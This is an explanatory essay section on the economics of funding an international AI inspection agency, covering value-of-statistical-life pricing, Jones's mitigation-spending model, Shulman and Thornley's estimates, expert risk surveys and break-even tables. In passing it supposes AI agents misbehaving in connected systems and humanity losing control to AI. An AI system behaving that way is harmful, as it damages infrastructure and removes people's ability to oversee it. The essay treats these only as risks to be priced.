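An agency that removes 7–32% of the risk, the range estimated above for an inspection mandate, is worth very little if the risk is small and an enormous amount if it includes human extinction. If extinction is possible, most of the value comes from saving lives rather than property, so economists have to assign a monetary value to deaths. Their results also depend heavily on how likely they think the disaster is.

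### Pricing small risks of death

The value of a statistical life comes from choices people make about small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Government analysts find these amounts by asking people directly, or by looking at what they pay for safety products and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

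These figures are prices for small changes in risk. Someone who earns $56,000 a year can pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, but can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. So the method can value a slight reduction in the chance of extinction, but it makes little sense for pricing extinction itself. The figures also rise with income, which is awkward when an analyst adds up lives across countries, because lives in rich countries get a higher value than lives in poor ones.

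### Jones's formula

After modeling how much extinction risk people would accept in exchange for growth, Charles Jones modeled how much they should spend to reduce that risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that AI development goes ahead and that people divide their income between consumption and "mitigation", meaning anything that makes extinction less likely. The danger occurs once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If humanity survives, everyone lives out the rest of their life.

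People should keep adding to mitigation until the last dollar they give up is worth as much to them as the safety it buys. Jones rearranges that condition into

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income that people spend on mitigation, and *δ* is the risk of extinction over the whole period. The responsiveness *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With a life valued at $10 million and average US consumption of $56,000, *V* is about 180.

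For a cautious estimate, Jones takes a responsiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

People who already spend 1.8% of a year's consumption on reducing the risk should not spend more, because the extra benefit would only match the extra cost. Raising that spending by 1% would cost them 0.018% of a year's consumption and reduce the 1% risk by a ten-thousandth of itself, or one chance in a million. Since their remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, one chance in a million of saving it is also worth 0.018% of a year's consumption.

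The full model replaces the fixed responsiveness with diminishing returns. Jones's baseline has a 1% risk, half of which spending cannot remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest, reducing the risk to 0.75%. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if the initial risk is 1% but only a fifth of it is removable. These figures exclude future generations. Including one future generation the size of today's population raises optimal spending in the baseline to 29.5% of GDP.

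Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. For instance, the risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, however, it was zero, either because the risk was very low or because spending did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, people in this model would spend nothing.

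For comparison, Jones cites Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount, and the pandemic was much shorter than a decade of mitigation. But the response shows that a rich country will give up a noticeable part of its income to avoid a small risk of death.

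### A problem with the ten-year results

The 15.8% figure looks too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Someone who consumes $56,000 a year would give up about $88,000 over ten years to reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Valuing a life at $10 million makes that reduction worth about $33,000, well under half of the $88,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he weighs the value of life, measured in years of consumption, against only one year's sacrifice. Counting all ten years of sacrifice has the same effect on the equation as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% result then corresponds to a 10% risk and the 8.3% result to a 5% risk. Spending is justified only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%, so a 1% risk no longer justifies any. The cautious 1.8% figure still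 holds for a single year of spending, but spread over ten years it becomes 0.18% a year.

The simulations use the same equation, so their 8.1% average is probably too high as well. Gilson (2026) reported in January 2026 that Jones still put the right amount at 1% of US GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year. With the correction, that conclusion can hold only if the danger in the next decade is several times larger than his baseline, or if mitigation works better than he assumes.

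There is little evidence about how well spending reduces extinction risk, because nobody has observed what happens when a country spends a year's GDP on it, so Jones tries a wide range of values. Experts have doubted some of the measures governments might fund. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 US-based experts three times in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts had limited optimism that most of these were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical as the study went on. The survey predates the 2026 break-ins, which may have changed some minds about feasibility.

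Even a perfect estimate of how much to spend on mitigation would not show that any of the money should go to this agency. A budget of $500 million is 0.16% of $310 billion, and governments could spend all $310 billion on safety research or defences against engineered viruses. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for research, and Gilson adds that he imagines international agreements and institutions like those for nuclear weapons. But the model includes only one kind of mitigation, so it can't be used to rank these options.

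### The case without future generations

Many arguments for preventing extinction rest on the huge number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think governments should avoid this reasoning. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any sacrifice today would be worth a minuscule reduction in the risk. Governments might have to cut medical care and pensions to pay for underground colonies whose residents would train to rebuild civilisation. Voters wouldn't accept that, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing far more than governments do now.

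Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, using estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's potential) over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Combined, these give a 17% chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade, and an American's chance of dying in such a disaster is about 1%.

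Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of protective measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The sum for American lives alone goes like this:

1. A disaster that kills 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people would kill five-ninths of the 330 million Americans.
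2. Reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Because the benefit comes at the end of the decade, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even if the analyst counts only the benefits to Americans alive today, who would receive about 80% of the total. With less cautious inputs (a 0.5 percentage point reduction in the risk of catastrophe, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

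The weak step is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This claim is a judgement about plausibility, and readers who disagree with it have no data to check.

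The result also has little bearing on AI in particular. More than 90% of the itemised spending is for protection against pandemics, and AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. On the same valuation, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe over the decade by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. This is a low threshold, but a government could meet it through research grants, without any inspections.

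### How likely experts think extinction is

Jones and the other two authors take their probabilities from people's opinions. The largest survey Jones cites, published in 2024, covered more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the mean was above 10%. In a survey two years earlier, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Ord's 10% is for the century after 2020. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, estimated in 2021 that the risk before 2070 was greater than 10%.

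Sceptical views of AI extinction risk are harder to quantify. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, considers extinction through AI possible but highly unlikely. His team found that extinction would be extremely difficult to bring about, and that pandemics were a more serious route to it than nuclear war or climate change. He still supports stronger safety measures.

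A yearly calculation requires the risk per year, which is about 0.1% on Ord's estimate and just over 0.2% on Carlsmith's. A 5% risk is about 0.05% a year if spread over a century, but 0.5% a year if it all falls in the next decade. In the corrected version of Jones's model, a 5% risk within ten years justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, while the same risk spread over a century justifies no spending.

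These estimates are probably less reliable than their agreement makes them seem. Shulman and Thornley mention a criticism that machine-learning researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting an event that has never happened. Some of the estimates also include outcomes in which humanity loses control but survives, so multiplying them by 8 billion deaths overstates the expected loss of life. But all of them predate the incidents of 2026, and respondents might give higher figures now.

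### RAND's approach: what must be true

Break-even analysis is especially useful when the probability of catastrophe is this uncertain. According to RAND, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, October 2025) examines what must be true for the benefits of different ways of preventing, limiting or responding to AI harm to justify their costs.

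The range of possible AI disasters is much wider than extinction. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes plausible AI incidents based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. For comparison, he puts the worldwide cost of the CrowdStrike outage at about $13 billion. Even the largest of these incidents would fall well short of a global catastrophe, but Jackson worries that they could become routine as companies connect AI agents to complicated systems, and that enough of them would cancel out much of what countries gain from AI.

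Whether an AI agency would be worth its cost depends on how often accidents happen. If the agency cost $500 million a year and CrowdStrike-sized AI accidents happened once a decade, the expected loss would be $1.3 billion a year, and the agency would have to prevent 38% of it to break even. If such an accident happened every year, preventing less than 4% of the expected loss would be enough.

An agency can also pass this test and still be a poor use of money. Jackson mostly proposes ways to limit the damage after something goes wrong. Companies could restrict what their agents can access and how fast they can act, and power grid operators could keep the ability to run the grid without AI. These measures work even if a developer outside the agency's reach built the misbehaving system. If $500 million spent on them prevented 10% of the losses and the same sum spent on inspections prevented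 5%, governments should fund these measures rather than inspections, even if both passed the test.

### Break-even figures for the agency

The same $500 million can serve as an illustrative running cost because it falls within the earlier estimate of $112–769 million for an inspection mandate. A reasonable worldwide value for a statistical life is $1.5 million, about 100 times world output per person. The ratio is similar in the United States, where a statistical life is valued at $10 million and output per person is roughly $85,000.

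Suppose first that the agency can prevent only incidents of the kind seen so far, and that there is a 10% chance each year of one costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the agency has to reduce the risk by 50%. At the other extreme, suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that AI kills all 8 billion people. The expected loss is then

0.1% × 8 billion × $1.5 million = $12 trillion a year

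and the agency breaks even by removing about 0.004% of the risk. An expected loss of $12 trillion may sound absurd, since it is a tenth of everything the world produces. For one person, though, it means paying $1,500 a year out of an average income of $15,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, which is roughly how American workers value smaller risks. The agency itself would cost each person about six cents.

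The last column of the table adds a delay cost of $120 billion a year, about 0.1% of world output. This should include only delay that the agency causes.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss a year | Risk reduction needed, $500 million agency | Risk reduction needed with $120 billion of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a $10 billion loss | $1 billion | 50% | 12,050% |
| 1% chance of 1 million deaths | $15 billion | 3.3% | 803% |
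| 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths | $150 billion | 0.3% | 80% |
| 0.001% chance of 8 billion deaths | $120 billion | 0.4% | 100% |
| 0.01% chance of 8 billion deaths | $1.2 trillion | 0.04% | 10% |
| 0.1% chance of 8 billion deaths | $12 trillion | 0.004% | 1% |

At these frequencies, ordinary incidents alone don't justify the agency. Without the delay cost, the 50% it would need is above the estimated range for every mandate. With the delay cost, no agency could come close to the required figure. If a $10 billion incident had a 50% chance of occurring each year, the figure without delay would fall to 10%, which an inspection mandate might achieve.

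Preventing disasters of intermediate size is enough to justify the agency if it causes little delay. In the second row, preventing 3.3% of the risk of a million deaths covers the budget, without assuming any risk of extinction. Once the rules cost $120 billion a year, however, the case depends on preventing extinction or something close to it. This is a good reason to debate a testing or inspection mandate separately from a ceiling on training.

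### What reverses the answer

The probability of extinction matters far more than the agency's running cost, as in the first section's hypothetical case. If the agency removes 7% of the risk, the low end for an inspection mandate that includes the United States and China, its benefit justifies a delay that costs $120 billion as long as the annual chance of extinction is at least 1 in 7,000. Ord's estimate is about seven times that. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 should reject the delay, because even an agency that removed all of the risk would barely break even.

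A larger delay cost can also overturn the result. If a halt on training cost 5% of world output, or $6 trillion a year, the agency and the halt would together have to remove 50% of a 0.1% yearly risk, just above the estimated range for a limits mandate, which ends at 49%. If the halt cost 1% of output, they would have to remove 10%, which is within that range but above its lower end.

If mitigation were only as effective as in Jones's baseline, spending $500 million a year worldwide for ten years would remove about 0.0014% of the risk, roughly a third of the 0.004% reduction the agency needs. Jones chose that assumption for programmes that take up a large part of GDP, so it may be much too pessimistic for the first half-billion, when the cheapest protections are still available. Even so, we can't assume that any agency would achieve the required reduction just because it is small.

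The agency could make extinction more likely. Its inspectors might leak a dangerous model, or its approval might make developers less careful. Suppose the agency has a 70% chance of reducing the risk by 5% and a 30% chance of increasing it by 12%. On average, it would increase the risk by 0.1%. With an expected loss of $12 trillion, that increase would cost $12 billion a year, 24 times the agency's budget. When the stakes are this high, governments should worry less about whether the agency costs $300 million or $800 million than about whether its security is good enough to hold unreleased models at all.

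### Whose lives count, and who pays

The global calculation values every life at $1.5 million, but a government may count only its own citizens and value their lives differently. For 330 million Americans valued at $10 million each, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction is an expected loss of $3.3 trillion a year. If the United States paid a quarter of the agency's budget and bore half of the $120 billion delay cost, the agency would have to reduce the risk by 1.8% for the country to break even. At $1.5 million a life, the required reduction would be 12%.

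A country of 50 million people with no AI industry might pay 0.5% of the agency's budget and bear little of the delay. If each citizen's life is valued at $1.5 million, the country would break even at about 0.003%. So the countries with the least to inspect have the clearest interest in creating the agency, while the country with the most developers has a much higher threshold. The early signatories of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models fit this pattern, although other explanations are possible.

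As a precedent for counting benefits to foreigners, Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included harm to people abroad in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide. They also give a practical reason for states to cooperate. On their cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the chance of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would be worth $646 billion to Americans. The United States wouldn't fund it alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost could all gain.

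Everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, including countries that don't pay to reduce it. If the United States paid half of that $1 trillion, it would come out $146 billion ahead. If other countries paid for everything, it would be $646 billion ahead. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and the measure might never happen. According to Gilson, Jones describes the AI laboratories as in a similar position. Each laboratory carries on because it reasons that slowing down alone wouldn't stop the race and that it may be safer than its competitors.

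A large AI power can't leave the work to others as easily, because much of the danger comes from its own developers. Suppose the agency would reduce risk by 20% with America and 5% without it. With an expected loss of $3.3 trillion, staying out would cost Americans $495 billion a year in extra risk and save them about $60 billion in delay. Joining would be in their interest even if they cared nothing for anyone else. If the yearly chance of extinction were 0.01%, staying out would cost only about $50 billion, less than it would save, and the selfish choice would be to leave the work to other countries. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a country is staying out from selfishness or because it thinks extinction is less likely.

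### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

Critics of this kind of arithmetic object that if a loss is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability still gives a large number. In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives with magic, and the expected value of handing it over would look very high. An agency that has to remove only 0.004% of a 0.1% risk needs about a 1 in 24 million chance of preventing extinction each year, which may seem uncomfortably similar.

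One reply is that the danger isn't tiny if the estimates are roughly right. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, roughly 1 in 8,000, and few people would call spending on crash barriers fanatical. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would be about eight times as dangerous for each person. Critics can answer that road safety saves a fairly predictable number of people every year, whereas the agency would almost certainly save nobody in any given year and might, very rarely, save everyone. Despite that difference, governments already pay for protection against rare disasters, such as nuclear accidents, which most reactors will never have.

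Another reply is that 1 in 24 million is only the break-even probability. An agency that removed 7–32% of the risk would have between a 1 in 14,000 and a 1 in 3,000 chance of preventing extinction each year. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million, as some philosophers suggest, could still support it. They would have to decide whether to apply that rule to each year's budget or to the whole programme, though, because any programme can be split into pieces small enough to fall below the cutoff.

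Leaving out future generations, as Shulman and Thornley do, also helps. It caps the loss at 8 billion lives, so nobody can justify a weak proposal by adding another trillion people who might be born. Even with this cap, a tiny probability of extinction can still justify some spending. At $1.5 million a life, a one-in-a-billion yearly chance has an expected cost of $12 million a year, enough to fund a small office to work on the risk.

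The critics have a stronger objection to how people use the break-even figure. A committee that only met twice a year and published a newsletter could also claim to remove 0.004% of extinction risk, and nobody could prove it wrong. The threshold is therefore too low to distinguish a good agency from a useless one. A defender of the agency should have to explain which dangerous events it would stop and how, and base the probabilities on observable evidence, such as how often inspectors find containment failures or how quickly developers fix them.
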